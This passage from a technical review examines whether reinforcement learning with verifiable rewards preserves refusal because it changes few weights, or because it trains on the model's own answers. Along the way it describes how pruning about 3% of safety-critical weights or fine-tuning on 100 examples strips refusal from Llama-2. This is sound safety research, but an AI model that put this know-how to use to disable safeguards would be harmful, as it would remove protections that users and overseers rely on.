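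On code, Qwen3-8B gained 4.0 points with GCPO and 1.1 with LoRA. That test had only 17 problems, so each problem was worth almost 6 points. Yang and colleagues note that keeping a layer's response to the selected directions does not guarantee the model keeps its abilities.

### Rotating the weights

In their most direct causal test, Zhu and colleagues changed the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In layer 20, they rotated the value and output matrices and reordered the attention heads, which are parallel units that each handle a slice of the layer's numbers. In layer 25, they only rotated the matrices. They then trained the altered model and compared which weights changed with those that changed in an ordinary run.

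The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high in the others. Zhu and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the shape of the pretrained weights determines where RLVR changes them. Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion.

The first concerns the reordered heads. The appendix describes how to reorder them but doesn't include a step for moving them back before computing the overlap. If head 3 moves to position 7, a fair comparison has to match the new head 7 with the old head 3. Otherwise it would pair unrelated weights, and the overlap could fall to chance even if every head trained exactly as before.

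This can't explain the result in layer 25, where the heads kept their places. But rotation changes the sizes of individual weights. For example, rotating the pair (0.020, 0.001) by 45 degrees gives about (0.013, 0.015). The second weight is 15 times its original size, so it needs a much larger update before its stored value changes. If rounding made RLVR's visible changes fall on small weights, rotation would move those changes to new positions.

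The rotation does not change any matrix's singular values, so the collapse shows that the update mask depends on how the individual numbers are arranged. Both explanations predict this. A better test would rotate the final update back and compare its direction with the ordinary update's. If the model's structure steers training, the two should point in similar directions even though different weights visibly changed. AdamW complicates this test too because it scales each weight's step separately, so SGD would be a better optimiser to use.

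### Whether RLVR and SFT change different parts of a model

Zhu and colleagues conclude that RLVR and SFT work in separate regions of a model. *GRRR* (2026) finds some support for this. When reinforcement learning follows SFT, as it usually does, the two stages turn the pretrained directions in nearly unrelated ways. But when the two methods started separately from the same base model, their updates were substantially more aligned. When SFT comes first, it may already make the changes that both methods would make, leaving different ones for reinforcement learning.

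The GRPO loss alone does not seem to move updates into a separate region from SFT's. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) applied the loss to fixed answers and compared the ten leading output directions of each update with those from SFT. The closest directions were typically 18.5 degrees apart for GRPO and 54.6 for DPO. The furthest were 76 degrees apart for GRPO and 90 for DPO, so GRPO shared its main direction with SFT but not the whole update.

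Sampling answers from the current model may therefore matter more than the loss. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that updates from on-policy distillation, which also trains a model on its own answers, had low overlap with principal weights in all seven models they studied (4.5% to 5.8%). These updates were also small and sparse, though, so rounding could again explain much of the low overlap.

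### What avoiding these weights would mean for refusal

Even if RLVR avoids directions of high curvature, it could still move the weights a long way in directions that matter for refusal. In a maths run, the curvature describes how answers to maths problems respond to changes in the weights. A direction could have almost no effect on those answers but a large effect on whether the model refuses a harmful request. The maths reward would produce only small gradients in that direction, but AdamW can turn even small gradients into steps of ordinary size.

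Where the weights change may also be a poor guide to which behaviour changes. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared two code models trained by reinforcement learning. Their weights differed by similar amounts in almost all 64 layers, but swapping layers between the models showed that the middle half accounted for the whole shift in behaviour and that the first and last quarters had almost no effect.

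A few directions can also produce most of an update's effect while changing nearly every weight in a matrix. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds one dominant direction in RLVR updates and describes it as a switch that activates reasoning. Yu and colleagues kept only the leading 1% of directions from an on-policy distillation update and scaled them up to the full update's size. The resulting model scored 41.5% on AIME24, compared with 39.4% for the full update and 29.2% before training. If refusal changes in a similar way, looking for a small set of altered weights could miss the cause.

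Even if RLVR avoided every principal weight, that might not explain why refusal survives, because these weights are only known to matter for reasoning. Liu and colleagues justified choosing them by showing that altering them sharply reduced reasoning performance, and Zhu and colleagues did not test refusal. The safety-critical weights, whose removal damages refusal much more than general ability, could be different ones. If many of them are small, they are among the weights that RLVR is most likely to change visibly.

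## Where refusal is stored, and whether the updates miss it

The update mask is easy to compute by comparing two copies of a model. Finding the weights that refusal depends on is much harder, and different methods find different weights. The third claim, that refusal does not depend on the weights RLVR changes, therefore remains largely untested.

### Safety-critical weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights behind refusal in two Llama-2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They scored each weight's importance to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to answering ordinary ones. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusal but much less for anything else, and these were considered safety-critical. Removing them from the 7-billion-parameter model reduced its refusals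 from all 100 test requests to fewer than ten.

Wei and colleagues call the effect on general ability mild because average accuracy on six tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before. But guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tests offer two options and three offer four, so a fall to 0.5 would remove about two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. They also counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so nonsense from a damaged model would count as compliance. The 3% may therefore include some weights that the model needs to write sensible answers of any kind.

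Removing a weight also changes it far more than RLVR usually does. In bf16, the smallest visible change to a weight is between 0.4% and 0.8% of its size, so setting it to zero is a change at least 128 times as large. Refusal could depend on these weights and still survive small changes to them.

The 3% probably leaves out much of what refusal needs, because a model must recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head in the 7-billion-parameter model. For more than half of the heads, the classifier told harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. The information refusal relies on is therefore spread widely through the model, and a method that excludes weights used for ordinary answers will miss many of the weights that produce this information.

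### Whether the same weights turn up each time

If the safety-critical weights are a fixed part of a model, different collections of harmful requests should lead to the same ones. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, using ten collections and several published methods for finding those weights. For each method, they divided the number of components found with all ten collections by the number found with at least one. They then repeated the calculation without the components that also matter for ordinary answers.

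| Method | What it selects | Overlap | Overlap without components used for ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | rows or columns of weights | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | weights in a LoRA addition | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Wei and colleagues used SNIP to get their 3% figure. Li and colleagues also tried SafeLayer, a method for finding a block of safety-related layers in the middle of the model, but could not reproduce its final step.

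They conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region. That seems right for the region as a whole, but the measure is strict, since a component counts as shared only if it is found with all ten collections. Ten random sets, each covering 3% of the weights, would have almost no weights in common. An overlap of 0.2 therefore suggests a common core.

It is less clear that this core has much to do with refusal. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. The weight is the same for every request, and the input size may not vary much, so Wanda would probably pick many of the same large weights for any text. The high overlap could mean only that Wanda's scores depend little on what the requests say.

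Li and colleagues also tested one kind of harm at a time. When they used SNIP and Wanda, collections with more similar content tended to give more similar sets of weights (correlations between 0.51 and 0.77). The weights behind refusing to help with cybercrime may therefore differ somewhat from those behind refusing to help with drugs. A maths run could then weaken one kind of refusal without affecting another, and an analysis based on a single set of safety-critical weights would not show the difference.

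### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal in a model's activations instead of its weights. As a model reads a prompt, each layer adds to a running list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. In 2024 they compared the average of these numbers over harmful prompts with the average over harmless ones:

r = average over harmful prompts − average over harmless prompts

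They found that refusal depended largely on this one direction, r.

Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully account for refusal. *RefusalGuard* builds on a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, in which the directions that control refusal form a multidimensional cone. Two directions can interfere with each other even when they are at right angles, so we cannot assume that they control refusal independently.

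The refusal direction also depends on the training method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary SFT, ORPO and SFT with written reasoning on three models. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the starting model's and from those produced by the other methods. In Qwen3-8B, the direction was strongest in layers 22 to 30 after SFT or ORPO, but after reasoning SFT it grew gradually through the whole network. Findings about where refusal is stored in Llama-2 may therefore apply poorly to newer models.

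Part of the mechanism may predate safety training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took the refusal direction from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and added it to the activations of an SFT version, which then refused 85% of inputs. The direction worked less well in the finished chat model, and the paper suggests the SFT model may simply be easy to push into refusing. But if safety training builds on something the model learned in pretraining, refusal depends on many more weights than safety training changed.

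A direction in the activations depends on the weights of every earlier layer and can affect every later layer, so it does not belong to any particular weights. The same study got the most useful direction from layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. RLVR changes a similar share of weights in nearly every layer, so it does not seem to skip the layers around layer 11.

Wu and colleagues found that SFT substantially changed the output layer of 7-billion-parameter models, while RLVR rarely did. The output layer helps determine whether an answer opens with a refusal, so changes there are one way SFT could plausibly damage refusal while RLVR spares it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

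### The first few tokens of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training is shallow, meaning it acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. A model usually continues as it began, refusing after an apology and helping if it has started to help. For a similar reason, Wei and colleagues prepared a set of refusals cut down to their opening phrases.

Shallow safety training suggests why RLVR and SFT might affect refusal differently even if they changed the same weights. In SFT, training on a written answer raises the probability of its first token, and maths solutions don't begin with refusals. In GRPO, the scores within a group add up to zero. If all eight answers to a maths problem start with the same word and two are correct, that word gets two scores of about +1.73 and six of about −0.58, which cancel out. The reward changes the opening only if correct and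 wrong answers tend to begin differently.

The cancellation is exact only when every answer's tokens carry equal weight, and some versions of GRPO divide by the length of the answer. It also concerns maths prompts, so we can't be certain from it how the model will begin its reply to a harmful request. But it means that RLVR can change many weights while putting little pressure on how answers begin.

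### Following the direction through training

Several studies have tracked the refusal direction through SFT. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that during SFT on general instructions, the direction drifted in all three models tested, with the largest shift early in training.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) report the closest published test of whether RLVR leaves the refusal mechanism intact. They trained four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths and on code, using both SFT and GRPO. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens in the GRPO runs, so long reasoning is less likely to confound the comparison than in Cho and colleagues' study.

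They measured 15 trained behaviours, including refusal of 400 harmful requests. Across 60 combinations of model and behaviour, SFT changed the result by an average of 4.96 percentage points and RLVR by 1.53. They also tested whether each change was reliably smaller than 5 points in either direction, a kind of test that Cho and colleagues' study lacked. The change was reliably below that limit in 47 of the 60 cases for RLVR and 32 for SFT.

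RLVR clearly changed only three results, all in Llama-3.1-8B. One was an improvement in resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, and none was the refusal rate on plain harmful requests. This is good evidence that RLVR does not usually cause large losses of refusal, but a 5-point margin could miss rises like the 0.6 to 4 points in four of Cho and colleagues' pairs.

To study the refusal direction, Elcock and colleagues measured how far apart the model kept harmful and harmless prompts:

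separation ratio = length of r after training / length of r before training

A ratio below 1 means that training has moved the two kinds of prompt closer together inside the model. RLVR largely preserved the separation, whereas SFT reduced it. SFT on maths with a weak KL penalty gave a ratio of 0.87 in Qwen2.5-3B, and a stronger penalty raised it to 0.92. Across saved copies of the models, the change in separation correlated with the change in refusal at 0.81.

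That correlation does not show that losing separation causes the loss of refusal. Its 95% confidence interval, from 0.54 to 0.92, implies it rests on only about 19 saved copies. If these come from both methods, the correlation could arise because SFT lowers both quantities and RLVR changes neither very much.

The ratio also ignores rotation. If r changed from (10, 0) to (0, 10), the ratio would be 1, although later layers that responded to the old direction might not respond to the new one. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a better way to study SFT, by measuring the direction's length, its angle and how much refusal still depends on it. The same measurements would be useful for RLVR.

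SFT could also move the weights further in these experiments. Its peak learning rate was 0.00002 on maths and 0.00001 on code, while RLVR used 0.000005 on both. After accounting for the number of steps and the SFT learning rate schedule, a weight that moved by the learning rate in the same direction at every step would travel about 4.7 times as far in SFT as in RLVR on maths, and about twice as far on code. SFT changed behaviour about three times as much as RLVR on average, so distance alone might explain a good part of the gap.

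Elcock and colleagues did not count changed weights. If the third claim is true, we would expect RLVR to preserve the direction, but the direction could also survive if RLVR changed the weights that produce it by amounts too small to disturb it.

### Comparing the two sets of weights

No published study appears to have compared an RLVR update mask with a set of safety-critical weights. The basic calculation would be simple:

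hit rate = number of safety-critical weights in the update mask / number of all safety-critical weights

If the updates are unrelated to which weights are safety-critical, they should change about the same share of safety-critical weights as of all weights. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, of which 3%, or 210 million, are safety-critical. An update that changed 20% of the model's weights would then change about 42 million safety-critical ones. Even a run with SGD that changed only 0.01% of the weights would change about 21,000 of them.

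The third claim holds only if RLVR avoids these weights almost completely. If RLVR changed 20% of all weights but only 10% of the safety-critical ones, that would show some avoidance, but 21 million safety-critical weights would still have changed.

Weight size makes a low hit rate hard to interpret. SNIP, the method for finding safety-critical weights, multiplies the size of each weight by the sensitivity of the loss to it. If refusal is equally sensitive to small changes in two weights, one of 0.1 and the other of 0.001, SNIP scores the first 100 times higher. It therefore favours large weights, and rounding also hides more of the changes to those weights.

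Principal weights, which also tend to be large, give a rough idea of how size affects which weights change. DeepScaleR's training visibly changed 22% of all its weights but only about 12% of its principal weights. A fair comparison would therefore match safety-critical weights with other weights of similar size from the same matrices. If RLVR changed safety-critical weights at the lower rate, it would still change about 25 million of the 210 million.

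Someone could run this test now without training a model. Li and colleagues located safety-critical weights in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. CodeR1, a released RLVR model, started from that same model, and Cho and colleagues found almost no rise in its harmful answers. If RLVR changed the safety-critical weights about as often as the matched weights, that would count strongly against the third claim, because refusal would have survived even though RLVR had not avoided the weights that refusal depends on.

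Counting hits still would not measure damage, since changes to different weights can cancel out. For a small update, a better estimate is

change in refusal loss ≈ Σ_i ( ∂L_refusal / ∂w_i ) · Δw_i

where L_refusal measures how improbable the model finds its usual refusals, and Δw_i is the change to weight i. Suppose 42 million changes each had an equally large effect on this loss. If they all pushed it the same way, their effects would simply add up. If their directions were random, the total would typically be only about 6,500 times the effect of one change, because it grows with the square root of their number. Refusal could therefore survive changes to millions of the weights it depends on if those changes had little to do with refusal. This calculation can also use the fp32 master copy, so it doesn't depend on which changes rounding hides.

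A researcher could test the claim more directly by restricting RLVR to chosen weights, as Zhu and colleagues did in *The path not taken*. One run would train only the safety-critical weights, and another would train only a matched set of other weights. If refusal survives because RLVR misses the safety-critical weights, the first run should weaken refusal much more than the second, provided both learn the maths equally well.

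### Freezing safety-critical weights during SFT

If a behaviour stays the same whenever its own weights do, freezing the safety-critical weights should protect refusal during SFT. Wei and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model. They ranked the weights by importance to safety, froze different shares of them from the top, and trained the rest on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model no longer refused:

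| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped noticeably after training on 10 examples, but hardly at all after 50 or 100. The improvement with 10 examples may not depend on which weights Wei and colleagues froze, because freezing any large part of a model could slow its training. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights would show whether the choice of weights mattered.

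These results are a serious problem for the fourth claim. In the last row, at least 67% of the weights stayed the same, similar to the 68.3% that Zhu and colleagues measured after RLVR in the UniReason model. The frozen weights also ranked highest for safety, so SFT was more certain to leave them unchanged than an ordinary RLVR run would be. Yet after only 100 examples, the model failed to refuse 89% of the harmful requests.

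Wei and colleagues suggest that SFT may create new routes through the model that bypass the old safety mechanism. The frozen weights could also receive different inputs from earlier layers, as in the example where the harmfulness score falls below its threshold. In both cases, refusal changes even though the weights that seemed to control it stay the same.

Other studies have reported more success. Li and colleagues cite two from 2025 in which refusal was preserved during later training, one by freezing safety layers and the other by freezing safety neurons. *SEAL* (2026) proposes a similar defence for mixture-of-experts models, which blocks updates to safety neurons in the experts that every token passes through. It estimates that safety neurons usually make up 1% to 3% of a layer's internal representation.

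The studies may disagree because they used different models and data and froze different units. Freezing a whole layer or neuron also freezes many weights that do not rank highly for safety, which could close off some of the alternative routes. Until someone compares these methods under the same training, the results show at most that freezing can sometimes help.

Behaviour can also recover when training leaves the weight change that suppressed it largely intact. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes models whose weights researchers had edited to reduce refusal. Much of the refusal came back after 1,024 steps of SFT on a general dataset, even though the researchers estimate that only about 0.1% of its answers were refusals and training had not reversed the edit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback did not restore refusal, but the two runs used different data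 and settings, so the researchers warn against attributing the difference to the training method. The recovery after SFT supports the idea that different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

### Forcing SFT to make fewer changes

Freezing a chosen set of weights tests whether location matters. A different experiment limits how many weights SFT may change and checks whether earlier behaviour survives better. Panda, Isik and colleagues (2024), in *Lottery Ticket Adaptation*, did this in three steps:

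1. Train a model in the ordinary way and record how far each weight moves.
2. Keep the 10% of positions where the weights moved furthest.
3. Return to the starting weights and train again, changing only those positions.

A model trained to follow instructions had a win rate of 19.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Ordinary SFT on a mixture of new tasks reduced the win rate to 0.5%, while training with 90% of the weights frozen reduced it only to 15.9%.

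This is some of the best evidence that sparse updates can preserve earlier behaviour. Panda and colleagues used the settings they had tuned for ordinary SFT, so the difference does not come from a lower learning rate. But the win rate measures the quality of ordinary answers, and refusal may be more fragile. Freezing 67% of the weights did little to protect refusal in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

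Freezing 90% of the weights also makes the total update smaller, unless the remaining weights move much further. To separate the effect of sparsity from that of size, Panda and colleagues' experiment would need a third run that changed every weight but kept the total update as small as the sparse one. If that run preserved the win rate equally well, the number of changed weights would not matter.

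RLVR's sparsity also arises differently. In Panda and colleagues' method, the frozen weights do not move, whereas in RLVR most of the weights that appear unchanged do move in the fp32 master copy. Their method selects the positions with the largest movements, while in RLVR a change is more likely to show after rounding if the weight is small. The protection they found may therefore not carry over to RLVR.

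Panda and colleagues also propose a version that would test location more directly, because it prevents each new task from changing weights that earlier tasks changed. If each task needed 1% of the model, there would be room for 100 tasks. Training a model this way on refusal and then on maths could show whether refusal survives better when the two sets of weights are kept apart than when an equally sparse update lets them overlap. If refusal survived no better, keeping a behaviour's own weights unchanged would seem to matter little.

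*LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) tested refusal with a related method based on LoRA. Ordinary LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, A and B, to each weight matrix and trains both. LoRI fills A with fixed random numbers and trains only B, and its sparse version also freezes 90% of the entries in B. After safety training with either method, Llama-3-8B refused more than 90% of harmful requests. After further training on eight language-understanding tasks, the LoRA model refused 48.4% and the LoRI model 97.5%. Their average accuracy on the new tasks was almost the same, at 87.1% and 86.6%.

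The result does not show that refusal survived because the two kinds of training used different weights. Zhang, You and colleagues report an average overlap of about 1% between the masks for different tasks. If that means 1% of all positions in B, two random masks that each cover 10% of B would overlap as much on average. Training on the new task could then have changed about a tenth of the entries that safety training used, yet refusal survived.

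Nor does LoRI leave most of the model's weights unchanged. The update to a weight matrix is

ΔW = A · (B with 90% of its entries set to zero)

Each non-zero entry in B affects a whole column of ΔW, because the random matrix A has essentially no zeros. The experiment used matrices of rank 32, so a column of ΔW stays at zero only if all 32 entries in the matching column of B are zero. With a random mask, that would happen in about 3% of columns. Before rounding, LoRI therefore changes nearly every weight in the matrices it adapts, and refusal still survives. LoRI does restrict the kinds of change that training can make, which may protect refusal without leaving many weights untouched.

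## The competing explanation: training on the model's own outputs

RLVR trains a model on its own answers, whereas SFT usually trains it on answers from another source. Several research teams think this difference, rather than the number of changed weights, explains why RLVR preserves old behaviour.

On-policy data is text sampled from the current model. On this view, training on it keeps the model's outputs close to what they were, which preserves old behaviour. It also changes the weights so little that rounding hides many of the changes. Sparse updates and surviving refusal would then have a common cause, and neither would cause the other.

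### Why a model's own answers move it less

For any prompt, the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, whatever the weights are. Changing a weight w cannot change that total, so

Σ_y π(y | x) · ∂ log π(y | x)/∂w = 0

The left side is, apart from its sign, the average gradient a model would get from SFT on its own unfiltered answers. Each answer would still push the weights somewhere, but on average the pushes would cancel. RLVR multiplies each answer's push by its reward r, and the average becomes

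average push on w = covariance of r(y) and ∂ log π(y | x)/∂w

The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to rise together and zero if they are unrelated. RLVR therefore pushes consistently only on what distinguishes rewarded answers from unrewarded ones. If correct and wrong answers are equally formal, a weight that affects only formality gets no consistent push. Training on outside answers pushes the model towards everything in them that it would not have written itself, including wording and format, usually in the same direction each time.

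This could explain why training steps seem to cancel more in reinforcement learning than in SFT, which helps to keep the updates sparse.

Shenfeld and colleagues make a related argument about outputs. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p. Of all the models that always solve it, the closest to the starting model keeps the correct answers in their old proportions and drops the wrong ones. Its divergence from the starting model is

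D_KL = − log p

If p is 0.25, the divergence is 1.39. A model could also succeed every time by always writing one answer to which the starting model gave a probability of one in a million, but its divergence would be 13.8. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the closest solution the model can represent. They acknowledge that the proof assumes a mathematical property that neural networks generally lack.

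### Forgetting at the same task score

To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use, comparing GRPO without a KL penalty to SFT. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek's R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, code and common sense.

They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and on old ones. GRPO improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by forgetting much more, and in maths even a small gain came with a sharp loss. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off under SFT as the 3-billion-parameter model.

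The learning rates overlapped, ranging from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT and from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for GRPO. A difference in learning rate is therefore a less likely explanation here than in comparisons of released models.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best was the KL divergence on the new task, taken in the opposite order from GRPO's penalty:

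average, over answers y sampled from the starting model, of log( π_start(y | x) / π_trained(y | x) )

In the language models, a curve fitted to this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71).

### A toy task with many right answers

Training a language model hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also used a small network with three layers. They first trained it to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. In this second stage, any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, and any odd digit for a picture of an odd one. Each picture therefore had several equally good answers, like a maths problem with many valid solutions. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

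With about 500 runs per method, they could compare several possible predictors of forgetting:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, order given above | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, opposite order | 0.93 |
| Change in activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |

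They gave no figure for update sparsity, which had disappeared when they trained in fp32.

Two further experiments come closer to showing that the predictor is also a cause. In one, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated, for each image, the mixture of correct labels closest to the network's original outputs. A network trained on those labels with SFT forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. In the other, they used SFT to train a network on labels produced by one already trained with reinforcement learning, and the new network matched it on both tasks. So SFT can preserve old abilities if the training answers require little change in the model's outputs.

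Both experiments used only the toy network, and all the R² values for weight change came from it. They therefore do not show how much better KL divergence predicts forgetting than weight change does in a language model. A three-layer network may store its old abilities very differently from a model with billions of weights.

### Whether wrong answers provide the protection

Another difference between GRPO and SFT is that GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely. Lai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that something in this part of the algorithm limits forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues take the proposed cause to be learning from negative examples, while Chen and colleagues take it to be the way the algorithm scores each answer, which they say Lai and colleagues regard as an implicit restraint on the update.

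To separate the two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions in four ways:

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Outside | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and trains only on the correct ones. It preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, which shows that a model can avoid most forgetting without learning from wrong answers. Training with SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT, but the wrong answers came from another model, so this result does not show what would happen with a fixed set of the model's own mistakes.

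Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the raw reward instead of comparing answers within a group. With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong answers contribute nothing, so the method is close to 1–0 Reinforce. The results for the two larger models were:

| Model and task taught | Gain, REINFORCE | Gain, GRPO | Loss elsewhere, REINFORCE | Loss elsewhere, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
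| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 17.8 | 18.4 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 8.6 | 14.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 7.5 | 60.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 5.7 | 17.0 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 6.4 | 8.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 11.9 | 29.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO's scoring is not why it resists forgetting. That seems mostly right, but on IFEval both models lost more under REINFORCE than under GRPO while learning no more. On Countdown, REINFORCE learned much less than GRPO, so its low forgetting there is weaker evidence. The scoring may add some protection, but Llama still lost far less under REINFORCE (7.7 points) than under SFT (27.8 points).

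The KL penalty does not seem to be the source either. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with and without it and found similar results, except when they trained the Llama models on IFEval.

### How recent the answers have to be

Training a model on its own answers was not enough to prevent severe forgetting in an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They sampled five answers per prompt once from the starting model, kept the correct ones and ran ordinary SFT on them, a method they called Self-SFT. After learning MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 34.6 points on other tasks with Self-SFT, 28.9 with outside answers and 0.3 with GRPO.

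The likely reason is that training changes the model, so the saved answers are no longer a fair sample of what it would write. Their average push is then no longer close to zero, and repeated passes over them keep moving the model in the same direction.

Sampling new answers before each pass over the data largely solved the problem. In two Qwen models, this method roughly matched or beat SFT's accuracy on IFEval and MMLU, with mild or no forgetting. Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on answers a model wrote during a GRPO run. The resulting model learned marginally less than the one trained with GRPO and forgot slightly more. This supports the toy result in real language models, although the answers came from the whole run, not just the final model.

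Training on a model's own fresh samples may not always protect old behaviour. Chen and colleagues simulated training with bell curves, one representing old knowledge and another the new task. When the model could form only one curve, it lost slightly more of its overlap with the old curve by training on its own samples (0.70) than by training on outside samples (0.64). When the model started with two curves, training on its own samples moved one towards the new task and left the other largely intact, while training on outside samples lost 0.12 of the overlap. In the two-curve case, training on outside samples needed a learning rate 15 times higher, because the model failed to learn at the lower rate.

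When Chen and colleagues moved the new task further away, training on the model's own samples began to cause forgetting too. A language model might therefore be less protected from forgetting when it learns a task very unlike what it can already do.

### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. Across 18 runs with their two smallest models, the correlation was 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of only 0.27. Taking the logarithm of the divergence raises the correlation to about 0.62. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct show part of the problem:

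| Task taught | Training | KL divergence | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| MMLU | SFT | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| MMLU | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Countdown | Self-SFT | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Countdown | SFT | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Countdown | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO on Countdown produced a much larger divergence from the original model than SFT on MMLU, yet caused far less forgetting. This may be partly because divergence adds up over tokens, so tasks with longer answers tend to give larger values. Comparing methods within each task is fairer, and on every task GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting.

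But the rule does not reliably rank the two kinds of SFT. In four of the six combinations of model and task, the kind with the smaller divergence caused the larger loss. KL divergence may therefore partly reflect which training method was used, because it is low after reinforcement learning and high after SFT. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the mismatch could be noise.

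### Whether a model's own answers also make updates sparse

If on-policy data causes sparse updates, SFT on a model's own answers should produce them too. Mukherjee and colleagues compared several models, again using their fixed tolerance:

| Training | Source of answers | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on filtered answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | the model itself | 91.2% |
| The same, with repeated sampling (RAFT++) | the model itself | 69.4% |
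| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | outside | 6.8% |
| DPO, two models | outside | 6.8% and 7.7% |
| DPO, Tülu 3 8B | outside, but familiar from earlier SFT | 81.4% |

SFT on the model's own answers left most weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers changed nearly all of them, so the loss function alone does not determine how sparse an update is. The KL penalty also made little difference in GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

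The comparison has some problems. Several of the models are public releases, and Mukherjee and colleagues do not compare the models' learning rates. They also count outside text as close to the model's own if the model has already been trained on it with SFT, which makes the category broad. One model in their main table seems to contradict the explanation. It went from pretraining to ORPO on existing answers with no SFT in between, yet 76.9% of its weights stayed the same.

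Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, changed SFT to give more weight to text that the model itself would be likely to write. Subsequent reinforcement learning moved the model's weights less than it did after ordinary SFT. This suggests that a mismatch between the SFT answers and the model's own outputs can affect how far later training moves the weights.

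Two comparisons across studies suggest that a sparser update does not always preserve more behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues' SFT on filtered answers changed few weights, but Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT, which follows essentially the same recipe, caused severe forgetting. Repeatedly sampling new answers reduced forgetting, even though the RAFT++ model, trained this way, had a less sparse update than the model trained on a single set of answers.

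The second comparison involves SFT on answers from a model trained with RLVR. Yu and colleagues found that this changed more than 70% of the weights, whereas Chen and colleagues found that similar training caused little forgetting. If both results held in the same model, its behaviour would have survived a dense update. These comparisons are only suggestive because the studies used different models and settings. A researcher could easily check them by counting the changed weights in Chen and colleagues' models.

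### When the reward is unrelated to safety

Cho and colleagues offer a theory of refusal itself. They treat writing an answer as first choosing a path, such as refusing or complying, and then writing the tokens. Let g be the probability that a path earns the reward and s the probability that it is safe. Among all possible models, the one that best balances reward against the KL penalty chooses each path with a probability proportional to

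π_ref(path) · w, where w = exp( g / β )

Here β is the strength of the penalty. It follows that the share of safe answers changes by

change in safety = covariance of s and w / average of w

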